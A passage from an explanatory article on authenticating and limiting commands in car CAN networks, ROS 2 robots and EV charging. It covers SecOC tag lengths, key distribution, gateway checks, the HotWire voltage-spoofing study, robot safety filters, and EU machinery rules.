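A 24-bit tag has 2²⁴ possible values, so one random guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 16,777,216. This sounds safe until the guesses come at the speed of a CAN network. An intruder who could send 2,000 a second would succeed about once every 2.3 hours on average:

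16,777,216 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 8,389 seconds

An attacker making 100 guesses a second would need just under two days on average to guess a correct tag. AUTOSAR notes that NIST, the US standards institute, generally considers tags of 64 bits or more long enough to protect against guessing. At 2,000 guesses a second, guessing a 64-bit tag would take an average of about 290 million years.

Receivers that use short tags therefore need to limit failed attempts. AUTOSAR's specification limits how many times a receiver can retry each message before discarding it, but for a different purpose. When a tag doesn't match, the receiver may have missed some earlier messages, so it can try again with the next plausible counter value. Each retry also gives a forged tag another chance to match. With two retries, the forger's odds improve from 1 in 16.8 million to about 1 in 5.6 million.

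The safer response to a long series of bad messages is to raise an alarm and slow the car down while the brake unit continues to accept valid commands. If the unit stopped accepting messages after ten failures, an intruder could disable it by sending ten bad messages.

Manufacturers can also weaken SecOC through the settings they choose. Profile 2 has no freshness value, so a recorded command stays valid for as long as the key does. AUTOSAR reserves this profile for systems that have no synchronized counter. Another optional setting lets a unit accept messages that failed the check. This may be useful during development, but it would defeat the purpose of SecOC in a car on the road.

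### After a restart or a run of lost messages

A receiver that loses track of the counter rejects genuine commands as well as false ones. SecOC Profile 3, which uses a 28-bit tag and sends only four counter bits, deals with this through regular synchronization messages. These carry the slower-changing parts of the counter in full and reset the message count to zero.

*Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* (Rosenstatter, Sandberg and Olovsson, 2019) gives an example in which the message counter has eight bits, the sender transmits two of them, and the receiver may retry twice. After its last successful check, the receiver can recover if it gets any of the next 12 messages. At 50 messages a second, that allows a gap of 0.24 seconds. If the gap is longer, the receiver may have to wait for the next synchronization message, which in the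 worst case comes 255 messages, or about 5.1 seconds, after the last message it verified.

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in that time. Under Profile 3, the receiver cannot request a synchronization message sooner. Rosenstatter and colleagues, one of whom worked at Volvo Trucks, proposed a fourth profile that allows such requests.

Saving every counter value to flash memory would avoid much of this problem, but flash wears out with repeated writing. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's design instead saves a ceiling, a number the counter has not yet reached, about once every 1,024 messages. After a restart, each unit continues from its ceiling, so it never reuses an old value. When the researchers switched their board off and on, the sender's counter went from 16,208,997 to 16,209,921.

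If only the receiver restarts, the skipped numbers cause it to reject genuine messages below its ceiling. It can reject up to 1,536 of them, or about 15 seconds of commands at the 100 a second used in the torque test. Saving the ceiling every 16 messages would cut the loss to 24 messages but wear out the memory faster. Even with less frequent saves, the researchers estimated that the memory would last 8.3 years at most, while some fleets keep their trucks for 15. Spreading the records over more of the memory could roughly quadruple its life.

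If the sender restarts about 64 times before the receiver accepts anything, the two counters drift too far apart and the prototype can't recover. The researchers did not test this case. None of these failures makes the receiver accept a false command, but a machine that ignores commands from its real controller can also be dangerous.

### What the main options cost

Besides SecOC, researchers have published many authentication protocols for CAN. Heavy vehicles have a newer design called SAE J1939-91C, from the engineering association SAE, and many robots can use DDS Security, which protects messages between programs. The options differ mainly in where they put the tag and how they distribute keys:

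| Option | Cost | Delay | Compatibility | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecOC Profile 1 | Half the data field | A tag calculation at each end | Classic CAN, if four bytes are enough for the command | Against outsiders and replays, with a short tag |
| CAN protocols with a separate tag message | Extra frames on the network | The receiver waits for the second frame | Leaves the original message unchanged | Room for a longer tag |
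| SAE J1939-91C | CAN FD hardware and a certificate system | Key setup, then a check on each message | Heavy vehicles with CAN FD | Against outsiders, with optional encryption |
| DDS Security | Certificates and extra processing | Most noticeable for small messages | Robot programs that communicate through DDS | Identity, permissions and encryption |

All of them use shared secret keys for routine messages. A digital signature would identify the sender more clearly, but AUTOSAR points out that the sender can't shorten it because the receiver needs the whole signature. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, eight times the size of the data field in a classic CAN frame.

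Lotto, Marchiori and colleagues compared 15 published designs in *A Survey and Comparative Analysis of Security Properties of CAN Authentication Protocols* (2024) and found that carmakers had adopted few such protocols. Most of the designs were meant to keep out external devices and gave weaker protection against a compromised control unit.

Separate tag messages suit trucks because the J1939 truck standard fixes the contents of certain frames. A manufacturer can leave those frames unchanged, so equipment from other companies can still read them. But the receiver has to match each command with its tag, even when frames arrive out of order or an intruder adds false ones.

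Maragkou, Grammatikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Authentication in the Presence of Malicious Messages and Packet Reorders*, tested a waiting list for unmatched frames on a Raspberry Pi. With half the traffic malicious and up to half the pairs in the wrong order, the receiver verified only about 5% of messages when the list had fewer than five entries, and all of them when it had more than 20. The longer list added a few milliseconds of delay on average, which is probably acceptable for a dashboard but could be too slow for a walking robot's balance corrections.

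CAN FD, a newer version of CAN, mostly avoids the shortage of space for authentication data because its frames hold up to 64 bytes. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha used it to send a 46-byte message, two bytes of the counter and a full 128-bit tag in one frame. In simulation, their hardware added about 1.3 microseconds of processing. The longer frame added much more time, occupying the network for about 386 microseconds, compared with 154 for an unprotected eight-byte command. For a designer who is short of network time, the size of the frame therefore matters more than the cryptography.

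J1939-91C also needs CAN FD, so older trucks built on classic CAN would need new network hardware to use it. SAE's *CAN FD Network Security* (2022) explains that authorized control units first identify themselves with certificates and then obtain a shared secret for protecting their messages. The slow certificate check therefore happens only during setup, and a fast MAC protects the traffic after that.

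The design has taken years to reach vehicles. SAE was still developing it in early 2025, according to Kvaser's *Q1 2025 J1939 and Vehicle Controls Blog* (2025). In April 2026, Zachos and Medam published reference tests for its key generation and cryptography in *The Golden Tester*, having run them on simulated control units. They suggest that manufacturers could use the tests to score their products at joint testing events. This would help because an engine controller and a brake controller from different companies cannot work together if they compute the key even slightly differently.

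### Protected messages in robots

Many robots run on ROS 2, the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is a framework that connects separate programs, such as those for vision, planning and movement. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for robot software. By default, its programs exchange messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard first developed for fields such as aerospace and defense.

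DDS has a security extension that developers can turn on. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), a paper on the framework's design, describes its three parts: programs authenticate each other with digital signatures, a policy limits what each program may do, and a key derived during authentication encrypts their messages. With the extension on, an intruder who joins the robot's Wi-Fi would need an approved identity to send a movement command, whereas anyone on the Vision 60's internal network could move that robot.

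Protecting commands can slow communication. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) measured the average delay of ROS 2 messages over a million samples, with and without DDS Security and a virtual private network, which encrypts the whole connection. It identifies the combination as requiring the most processing and potentially causing the most delay.

Message size also matters. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) tested DDS Security in a medical system and found that it increased the delay for small messages over Ethernet, because encrypting and checking each message takes a fixed amount of processing. Sending messages in batches almost eliminated the loss of throughput. Batching works for sensor records, but a robot can't delay a command to a leg while it waits to fill a batch.

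These delays may lead developers to protect only some of a robot's messages. If so, they should protect movement commands first. Sabouri notes that DDS Security can set permissions for individual topics, the named channels that programs use. A developer could therefore let a camera program publish pictures but not walking commands.

DDS Security leaves two gaps. It doesn't cover Zenoh, an alternative to DDS that ROS 2 has fully supported since 2025. Zenoh is designed to cope better with unreliable wireless links, but a robot maker who switches to it has to set up other protection. DDS messages also usually go no further than the robot's computers. If the last link to a joint motor is ordinary CAN, a device on those wires can still imitate the computer, even if the robot's programs have authenticated each other.

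### When every receiver has the key

A shared key proves that some holder of the key sent a message. If only two units hold the key, the receiver knows that the other one sent it. However, CAN broadcasts its messages, and several units often need the same message.

*Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (Cena, Seno and Scanzio, 2025) gives the example of wheel speed. The antilock brakes use it to prevent skidding, the dashboard uses it to display the car's speed, and the stereo may use it to adjust the volume. If they all share one key to check the wheel sensor's messages, each can also forge those messages. An intruder who infects the stereo could then send a false wheel speed with a valid authentication tag, and the brakes would accept it.

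This reopens the route from entertainment system to brakes that the Jeep researchers used. It also affects newer networks. In *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road*, Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) mathematically checked CANsec, the security layer for CAN XL, and MACsec, its equivalent for Ethernet. At the time, both protected against outsiders but not against a compromised member of the group. The team concludes that CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests and that replacing it would not by itself solve the problem.

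Giving the wheel sensor a different key for each of its three receivers would keep the brakes from accepting speed readings forged by the stereo. But each message would then need three authentication tags. At 24 bits each, the tags would take nine bytes, one more than a classic CAN frame can carry, even without the speed reading.

Another option is a central monitor that shares a different key with each unit and checks all the traffic. It can corrupt a false frame partway through so that every receiver discards it, whereas some detectors only raise an alarm. Serag and colleagues report very low rates of false alarms for this method, since a cryptographic check doesn't depend on guessing what normal traffic looks like. But the monitor has to finish its calculation before the frame ends, and the units lose this protection if the monitor fails.

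Cena and colleagues prefer a chain of one-time keys. The sender picks a random number and puts it through a one-way function H, one that nobody can practically reverse. It repeats this many times to make a list, then uses the list backwards. Every receiver gets the last result, K₀, by a secure route. The first message contains K₁, the second K₂, and so on. For message number j, a receiver checks that:

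H(Kⱼ) = Kⱼ₋₁

The infected stereo can confirm that K₁ leads to K₀, but it can't work out K₂ before the sensor reveals it, so its false message fails even if the ordinary tag is valid. This method requires much less computation than a signature.

The method works only if nobody can hold a message back. An intruder who delayed the frame with K₂ until K₃ had been released could put K₂ in a false message. Cena and colleagues consider such a delay impossible on a single shared pair of wires, and they assume that an intruder can't reprogram the bridges between networks. The assumption about bridges is a large one for cars like the 2011 test sedans, in which compromised units passed messages from one network to another.

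A network chip can also restrict the infected unit itself. *CAN Disabler* (2026) describes one that sends only messages whose identifiers are on a fixed list, even if someone has rewritten the unit's software. A stereo with this chip couldn't send a wheel-speed message even if it had the wheel-speed key. The chip also limits how often the unit sends each message, so the unit can't easily flood the network. The extra processing time was short compared with the normal interval between messages. The unit's own software must not be able to change the list, or an intruder could add to it.

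Authentication does not help if the intruder controls the wheel sensor itself, just as a certificate could not expose an infected charging dock. The brake system then has to check the sensor's data against other evidence, such as readings from the other wheels, and limit what any accepted command can do.

### Keeping keys out of reach

Any software that gains full control of a unit can read the keys in its ordinary memory. A hardware security module is a protected part of a chip that stores keys and does the calculations that use them. The unit's main processor sends the module a message and gets back a tag, but never receives the key.

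Lotto and colleagues describe three versions from EVITA, a European research project on vehicle security:

- The full module handles both shared keys and signatures. It is for units that communicate with the outside world, and its designers aimed for more than 20 years of security.
- The medium module is for communication within the vehicle and also keeps keys away from the main processor.
- The light module, for sensors and actuators, only speeds up encryption and leaves the keys to the main processor.

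The parts that move the machine get the cheapest version, which offers the least protection, because a car has many sensors and actuators and better modules would cost more. A designer could accept a light module in a window motor but pay for a better one in the brakes.

Even a full module can't detect whether the software requesting a tag is genuine or infected. An intruder who controls the pedal unit can therefore use its module to tag false commands for as long as that control lasts. The module does prevent the intruder from copying the key to another device and using it after a mechanic has repaired the unit. Secure boot adds to this protection by making it harder for altered software to keep using the module after a restart.

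Keys can also leak before they reach the machine. Sabouri describes a 2025 demonstration with altered copies of SROS2, the tools that developers use to create keys for ROS 2. The altered tools appeared to work normally but sent the keys elsewhere. Someone with those keys could join a robot's protected network as an approved program, even if the robot stored the keys safely.

### New parts and withdrawn keys

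A replacement brake unit arrives without the car's secret key, so the rest of the car will reject its messages until someone installs the key. In Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's design, a technician does this through service access. This makes the diagnostic connection a risk again, because anyone who can install the key in a genuine part may also be able to install it in a hostile device. The function that installs keys needs at least as much protection as the one that replaces firmware.

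Certificates make it easier to replace parts. Under J1939-91C, a new part could present its certificate and then receive the shared secret, so a technician would not have to handle the secret. But whoever issues the certificates decides which parts work, and independent manufacturers could lose access even if their products are safe.

In May 2026, the industry association CAN in Automation (CiA) and two partner organizations warned that new vehicle security rules could make it harder or impossible to install hand controls and other electronic adaptations for disabled drivers. They see promise in a standard gateway to the vehicle's network. A gateway seems better than asking manufacturers to leave the network open, because it could give an approved hand control the messages it needs without giving it access to the rest of the network.

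Withdrawing access is harder than granting it. If a thief takes a control unit that holds a group key, the owner can't cancel only that unit's copy. All the remaining units need a new key, and any unit that is switched off or disconnected during the change will stop working with the others. Serag and colleagues found that few CAN studies deal with removing a compromised insider. In those that do, removal takes about as long as setting up or replacing keys.

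ROS 2 can reject one identity without changing the others. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* reports that the Humble release added certificate revocation lists, which name certificates that programs should no longer accept. If a warehouse loses a robot, its operator can add that robot's certificate to the list. But the other robots must receive the updated list, and one that was switched off when it was sent out may still accept the missing robot's commands after restarting.

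## Limiting what an accepted command can do

A missing robot whose certificate still works, or a robot whose software an intruder has taken over, can send commands that other robots accept as genuine. The possible damage depends on what the receiving machine lets the sender do and whether anything besides software limits its motors.

### Five conditions for one command

Authorization can depend on much more than the sender. Suppose a car's parking assistant tells the steering unit to turn the wheels. After authenticating the command, the steering unit could apply five conditions:

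- Sender: the command comes from the parking assistant, not the stereo.
- Function: the parking assistant may steer, but may not change the steering unit's settings.
- Range: the angle is within a set limit, and so is the change since the last command.
- Time: the driver started the parking session less than three minutes ago.
- Operating state: the car is moving at less than ten kilometres an hour.

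If any condition fails, the steering unit rejects the command. An intruder who controlled the parking assistant could still scrape the car along a wall, but could not turn the wheels sharply on a highway. The steering unit has to get the car's speed from the wheel sensors, because an infected parking assistant could report a false speed.

### A docked robot with valid keys

Now suppose robots 7 and 8 are charging at neighbouring docks in a warehouse, and an intruder has taken over robot 7, whose keys are still valid. The warehouse could limit it with rules like these:

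| Request from robot 7 | Decision | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start charging | Accept | Only at its own dock, and only up to the dock's current limit |
| Report a fault | Accept | At most ten reports a minute, which the fleet service stores as plain text and never runs |
| Move robot 8 | Refuse | No robot may command another robot's motors |
| Install firmware on robot 8 or the dock | Refuse | Only the update service may start an installation, and the file needs the manufacturer's signature |

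The warehouse can't rely on robot 7 to follow these rules, so the dock, robot 8 and the fleet service each have to enforce their own part. They should also refuse any request the rules don't list. Shark's cloud service lacked this kind of limit, so someone with one vacuum's certificate could command others.

Robot 7 could still send false fault reports and waste a technician's time. It could also leave its dock and drive into robot 8, because the rules cover messages between machines and don't restrict how robot 7 itself moves.

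### A gateway that checks which program is asking

Designers can also separate a machine's networks. The separation is strongest when nothing links them. A robot maker could connect the camera to the internet through a computer that has no wires to the motors, but then nobody could drive the robot remotely or update its motor controllers over the air. Most manufacturers want those features, so they link the networks through a gateway.

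A car's gateway usually filters messages by their identifier and route. This made sense when every control unit had one simple job. But the computer that connects a modern car to the internet runs many programs, and the gateway can't determine which one sent a message, so an infected music app could imitate the app that unlocks the doors.

*SECV*, a paper by Kayondo, You and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reviews five sets of attacks that researchers demonstrated on Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Jeep and Tesla cars. The attacks began on the internet-connected side and got past the gateway, in some cases by replacing its firmware.

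Their design adds a checking program to the connected computer, in a protected area of the processor that the ordinary operating system can't change. It works in five steps:

1. The carmaker lists the messages each app may send, and signs the app and its list together.
2. When the app starts, a small protected part of the operating system verifies the signature and gives the list to the checking program.
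3. The checking program sets aside a separate area of memory for the app's outgoing messages. Most of the operating system can read this area but can't write to it.
4. When a message is ready, the checking program identifies the app from the memory area that holds the message. If the message is on the app's list, the program adds a message authentication code and sends it.
5. The gateway verifies the code, then applies its usual filters.

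Only the checking program can use the hardware that sends messages to the gateway, so an intruder who controls the ordinary operating system can't bypass that program.

The researchers built the system on a commercial automotive board. The checks added an average overhead of 6.5% to transmission. When messages followed each other without a gap, the system lost an extra 1.5% of the short ones. It lost none when the researchers replayed traffic recorded from real cars, where the gaps between messages were never shorter than a millisecond. Creating and verifying the authentication codes added about 181 microseconds to a round trip, well under the 10 milliseconds that CAN messages can typically tolerate.

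These results show that a car could run the checks with acceptable overhead, but they don't measure how well the checks would stop an intruder. Kayondo and colleagues argued from the design that the checks would block the attacks they considered, but did not report trying to break them. The design also depends on about 6,000 lines of trusted code having no serious mistakes.

The design checks messages from the connected computer but assumes that the units on the driving network can be trusted. Messages from a device wired directly to that network, like the ones car thieves use, would bypass the check.

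The gateway also has to let useful messages through. Owners want to unlock their cars by phone, and carmakers need to run diagnostics and deliver updates. If an intruder hijacks the app that is allowed to unlock the doors, the checking program will let the intruder unlock them. The researchers suggest limiting how often each app can send messages. That would hinder an intruder who needs to send hundreds of messages, but not one who needs only a single message to open a door.

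### A voltage that the charger only reported

A sender with permission to report a measurement can also report a false one. *HotWire*, the 2026 paper on the DIN 70121 charging standard, tested what cars do when a charger's report doesn't match the voltage at the plug.

An electric car keeps its battery disconnected from the charging socket until fast charging begins. The charger first raises the voltage at the plug to match the battery's, because connecting two very different voltages would cause a dangerous surge of current. The charger then reports this voltage to the car, which closes the switches that connect the battery. The standard expects the voltages to match but doesn't require the car to measure them.

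The researchers' imitation charger reported a matching voltage when the real voltage at the plug was zero. Three of the four cars connected their batteries anyway, and current flowed out of the car into an electrical load:

| Car | Connected its battery? | Longest discharge | Estimated energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxgen n7 | Yes | 60 minutes | 1.25 kWh |
| Hyundai IONIQ 6 | Yes | About 26 minutes | 0.5 kWh |
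| Unreleased CMC model | Yes | About 2 minutes | 0.05 kWh |
| Tesla Model Y | No | None | None |

None of the three vulnerable cars alerted the driver. The Model Y refused to connect and logged a failed check of the external voltage, so the researchers concluded that the car had measured the voltage itself.

The missing check is simple. A car should close the switches only if:

|measured voltage − battery voltage| ≤ tolerance

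If the battery is at 350 volts and the tolerance is, say, 10 volts, a measurement of zero fails the check, whatever the charger reports. The researchers say the vulnerable cars already contain suitable sensors, so new firmware could fix the flaw. Two manufacturers promised such updates within 6 to 12 months. Most of the cost would come from safety testing, because a mistake in the software that connects a high-voltage battery could be dangerous.

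The paper is inconsistent about whether encryption would help. According to its recommendations, the newest charging standard, which requires encryption and certificates, would eliminate the attack. But according to its discussion section and the *HotWire* website, the standard would not prevent the discharge if the car still trusted messages more than its own sensors. The second position is right, because certificates could keep out a homemade device, but a genuine charger with infected software could still send a false voltage over a properly encrypted connection. SaiFlow's work on the XCharge charger shows that an intruder can gain that kind of control.

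The researchers chose the four cars for their varied battery systems, so the "three out of four" result can't be used to estimate the share of all electric cars with this flaw. In *DrainDead*, Löw, Bayerl and colleagues (2025) also discharged parked cars from several manufacturers, which independently supports the existence of the flaw. The two studies got consistent results on the IONIQ 6, the only model both tested.

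The team did not meter the current, so it estimated energy use from the load's rated power and the length of each test. The longest test used only about 2% of the battery's capacity, so it did not demonstrate the website's claim that the attack can drain a battery until the car won't start. The researchers calculated that an overnight attack could drain much more, but they did not test this. The attack operated a battery switch and gave no control over the car's movement.

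A physical check can also protect a car after charging has begun. Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute tried to overcharge a car in tests on a slower type of charger. The car's battery system detected too much power and disconnected itself, according to E-Mobility Engineering (2026).

### Limits outside the software

A voltage check in software disappears if an intruder replaces the software. A hardware interlock is harder to remove because it is a circuit or mechanical part, which blocks an action unless a physical condition holds. In the warehouse, each dock could press a switch on the robot that cuts power to its wheel motors. The dock would release the switch only when the fleet service had assigned the robot a job, so robot 7 could not leave on its own and hit robot 8.

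An emergency stop needs the same independence. A button on the robot's body, wired directly to the motors' power supply, would still work if an intruder cut off the operator's network connection, as was possible on the Vision 60.

Cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop a wheeled robot with brakes, but it can make a walking robot collapse onto someone. A designer could instead have the emergency button send a command to kneel and start a separate timer that cuts the power three seconds later. Infected software might block the command, but it could keep the robot running for only those three seconds.

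Speed limits reduce the harm from whatever the other safeguards miss. The energy of a moving robot rises with the square of its speed. Sabouri's 50-kilogram example carries 225 joules at three metres a second but only 25 at one metre a second:

½ × 50 × 1² = 25

Similarly, limiting the current to a motor limits the force the motor can apply. An intruder must not be able to raise these limits through the same connection that carries ordinary commands. A separate safety controller could enforce them, or the manufacturer could fit a motor too weak to exceed them. The second option is more secure but less flexible, since a robot too weak to crush a hand may also be too weak to lift a patient.

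For repairs, a machine can require consent from someone beside it, much as a driver consents before a baler controls a tractor. A technician might have to hold down a button on the robot while a remote engineer tests its leg motors, and the test would end when the technician let go. The button would stop a distant intruder from starting a test unnoticed, but it wouldn't stop an intruder whose software was already on the technician's laptop, because the technician would hold it down for what looked like a normal test. At an unattended dock nobody can press the button, so the machine should keep its service mode disabled there.

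### Where safety filters fall short

A fixed speed limit slows a robot even when nobody is near, so researchers have developed safety filters. These programs run between the robot's motion software and its motors, and change a command only when it could cause a collision.

In a simple filter, d is the distance between the robot's arm and an obstacle, and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The filter calculates:

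φ = d_min − d

If φ is negative, the arm is far enough away and the filter leaves the command unchanged. If φ is positive, the arm is too close, and the filter picks the command nearest to the original that makes φ fall at a set rate or faster. More advanced filters also account for the arm's speed, and some intervene earlier.

The rate is hard to choose. If it is too low, a fast-moving arm may hit the obstacle before turning away. If it is too high, the motors may be unable to achieve it, in which case no command satisfies the filter's rule.

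A rough calculation shows why the arm's speed matters. An arm that slows by five metres a second every second needs this much room to stop:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × 5)

At one metre a second, the arm needs 10 centimetres to stop, so a filter that intervened at 5 centimetres would act too late. At half that speed, the arm needs 2.5 centimetres and would stop in time.

In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety filters for humanoid robots. They found tasks that a robot could complete safely, but not if it had first carried out another ordinary, harmless request. That request left the arm in a position or at a speed from which the filter could not prevent a collision. Each filter failed in at least one simulated case, and the team reproduced one failure per filter on a real Unitree G1.

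In these failures, every request came through the normal user interface from a user entitled to make it, so authorization checks on the sender and the function would have accepted them all. A range check on each request might not have helped either, because the danger came from the order of the requests.

The tests on the real robot used only its upper body and one fixed obstacle. The study also made the strong assumption that the attacker knew the filter's settings and the layout of the room. Bao and colleagues say they can't estimate how common such failures are. In cases they had already selected as vulnerable, about 35% of randomly chosen extra requests caused a failure, and their search tool raised this to about 66%. According to the paper's abstract, the tool found three times as many attacks as random search, but the paper's results give 1.86 times as many.

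The researchers suggest refusing new requests once a robot has scheduled its tasks, which would make it safer but less useful. For example, a hospital robot delivering medicine could not accept a more urgent errand on the way. A better filter would predict whether the robot could still avoid the next obstacle after each movement, but the researchers describe this as an open problem. They also warn that an existing emergency stop can make a humanoid fall, so a designer can't simply rely on one to back up a weak filter.

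### When a check refuses too readily

Every check sometimes refuses a genuine command. If 200 robots each dock ten times a day, and a check wrongly rejects one docking in a thousand, two robots a day will fail to charge:

200 × 10 × 0.001 = 2

A technician in a warehouse can deal with a wrong refusal, but even one may be a serious problem for a robot that delivers medicine at night or a car at the only charger for miles.

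Intruders can also exploit how readily a machine stops. *Brokenwire*, an earlier study of fast charging, interrupted charging sessions by radio from up to 47 metres away, in tests on eight vehicles and 20 chargers. The cars and chargers did nothing physically dangerous, but interrupted charging could leave a bus without enough power to run. The study warned of serious consequences for electric buses and other public services.

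Kayondo and colleagues accept a similar drawback. If their system finds altered firmware at start-up, it may halt the start-up or cut the connected computer off from the driving network. They call this a deliberate trade-off in favour of safety. The trade-off seems good if the car can still drive without its apps, but poor if it stops an ambulance from starting.

Rescuers are a harder case because they have no credentials. If a robot stops in a doorway during a fire, firefighters need to move it at once. A mechanical brake release would let them push it aside without logging in. A stranger could also use the release to push the robot, but not to drive it or change its software.

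Designers can choose how each function responds to a suspect input. If a charger's voltage seems wrong, a parked car can safely leave its battery disconnected. A moving car can't just ignore a suspect steering command, because failing to steer around a bend is also dangerous, so it needs a fallback such as a mechanical link to the steering wheel. Designers could also allow more people to stop a robot than to start it, although this would make the robot's work easier to disrupt.

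### The Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218:2025

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots and many other machines, makes some of these limits compulsory from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023).

According to Phoenix Contact, the regulation has a new section called "Protection against corruption". The trade publication Motion and Mechatronics explains that cybersecurity threats must not compromise a machine's safety functions, and that manufacturers have to review their existing safety designs. Manufacturers must protect the software and data that safety depends on against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to that software. This evidence would help investigators after a takeover.

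For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation restricts a remote supervisor's commands by function and operating state. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. It must also carry out its own safety functions when it receives a remote order, so an intruder with a supervisor's account should not be able to override its collision protection.

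Remote-controlled machines must respond only to the intended control units. They must also stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a validation signal does not arrive in time. Stopping automatically would help when an intruder cuts off the operator, but not if the intruder can also send valid signals.

Under the rules for autonomous machines, a machine must not operate when its supervisory function is inactive, so a network failure could leave it stranded.

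ISO 10218:2025, the two-part international safety standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 editions in early 2025. It added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety. The standard is voluntary, and it doesn't cover home robots such as a robot vacuum or a household humanoid.

European rules on AI in machines are less settled. According to the opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), the EU removed machinery in May 2026 from the high-risk rules that apply directly under its AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, more than a year and a half after the regulation starts to apply. In the article's hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognize a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and the forklift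 keeps no record that could explain why. The rule on corruption will already apply by August 2028, but it mainly covers tampering, and nobody tampered with the forklift in this example.
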